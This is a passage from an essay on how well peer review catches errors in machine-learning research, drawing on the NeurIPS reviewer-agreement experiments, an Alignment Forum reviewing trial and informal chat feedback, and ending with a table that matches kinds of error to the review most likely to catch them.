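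In 2014 NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, tested whether referees agree by having two separate committees judge the same 166 papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and estimates that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process ran again. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would disagree on about 35%, so the real committees did only a little better than chance.

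Two committees can agree about a paper and both be wrong, for example if they miss the same bug. They can also agree that a paper is correct but disagree about whether it matters.

The length of a review isn't a reliable guide to its quality either. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022 in which people rated reviews padded with uninformative text as better than the originals.

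### A trial on the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum is a site for AI alignment research, closely linked to LessWrong. In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried giving its posts the attention a journal referee might. They wanted a better idea of what peer review for the field would look like, as they explained in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*. They wrote the reviews together and published them so the posts' authors could answer.

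One review covered "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", in which Daniel Kokotajlo imagined what AI developers could build with a trillion times more computing power. According to the extracts in LessWrong's *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, the reviewers thought the question was important but wanted to know what the extra computing would achieve, such as what a system would gain from 50,000 steps instead of 1,600.

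The reviewers also argued that the post relied on hardware that didn't work yet or couldn't be scaled up, although Kokotajlo had said that scaling alone would be enough. Kokotajlo replied that it didn't matter whether anyone reached that much computing power soon. The post was about a forecasting model that Kokotajlo had assumed readers knew. Kokotajlo wrote a follow-up after talking to Shimi.

This exchange turned up no bug, but it exposed a missing step in the explanation. Readers who already knew the forecasting model would have filled in that step themselves, perhaps without noticing, so a few friendly replies from regulars might never have revealed it.

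The project seems to have stopped after one round, and it is unclear how many hours each review took. In a separate discussion, *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, one commenter objected that reviewers would need better judgement than the authors, which seemed unlikely. Another wasn't confident that in-depth reviews were worth the time of two senior researchers, Buck Shlegeris and Rohin Shah. The commenter pointed out that both had already spent a lot of time arguing about the disagreements behind many of the most popular posts.

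The first objection is based on too high a standard for reviewers. Shimi and colleagues didn't need better judgement than Kokotajlo to notice that a step was missing. The second is harder to answer, because a senior researcher who spends a day on somebody's post loses a day of research.

### What a quick reply does better

Close reading usually happens after the work is finished. Suppose a learner plans to spend twelve weeks mapping concepts in a small model and describes the plan in a channel. Somebody asks, "What happens if you shuffle the words?" The learner tries it that afternoon and sees the same pattern with the words shuffled. A careful reviewer might find the same problem in week thirteen, after the learner has already spent twelve weeks on the project.

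Even an unreliable warning can be worth having at that stage. If a two-minute reply has a 5% chance of saving the twelve weeks, it saves three working days on average.

A reader of *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* had been looking for hierarchies in the information tokens carry about their letters, and had thought there was some signal. The reader called the post "a useful update to rethink what I was observing". Anyone who remembered the post could have given the same warning by linking to it.

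A channel can also bring together people who notice different things. Different readers commented on the two forum posts, raising the effect of whitening, the choice of random words, the missing joy arrow and the construction of the axes. A single referee would probably not have found all four. These readers had a full write-up in front of them, so a chat message would need to link to one to get the same range of objections.

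Not every suggestion helps. Another commenter recommended newer similarity measures but admitted not knowing whether any would work better. Following up every such idea could easily take longer than the original project. A suggestion is more worthwhile if it comes with a reason to expect a different result, as the proposed control for the lie-detecting probe did.

The table matches common errors with the review that takes the least effort and still has a reasonable chance of catching them. "Observed" means that someone caught an error of this kind in a case described above or in the work on sparse autoencoders. The choice of review is an inference in every row.

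| Kind of error | Review likely to catch it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A missing baseline or control that specialists know about | Chat reply, ideally before the experiment | Observed in forum comments; inference for chat |
| Relevant earlier work missing | Short reply from someone in a neighbouring field | Observed in a forum comment; inference for chat |
| A question too unimportant to pursue | Chat reply from an experienced researcher | Inference |
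| A missing step in the argument | Close reading by someone outside the author's circle | Observed in the Alignment Forum review |
| A slip in a formula or worked example | Close reading with pen and paper | Inference |
| A plot that would look the same whatever the data | Close reading of the text and plotting code | Observed in the concept-geometry dispute |
| A quantity the author discusses but never calculated | Close reading of the code | Observed in the concept-geometry dispute |
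| A pattern caused by the method of measurement | New controls, often suggested in a short comment | Observed in the concept-geometry dispute |
| Test examples accidentally included in the training data | Inspection of the data and code | Inference |
| A result that depends on one model or random starting point | Replication with other models and starting points | Inference |
| Invented data or unreported failed experiments | Access to raw records, and possibly no review at all | Inference |
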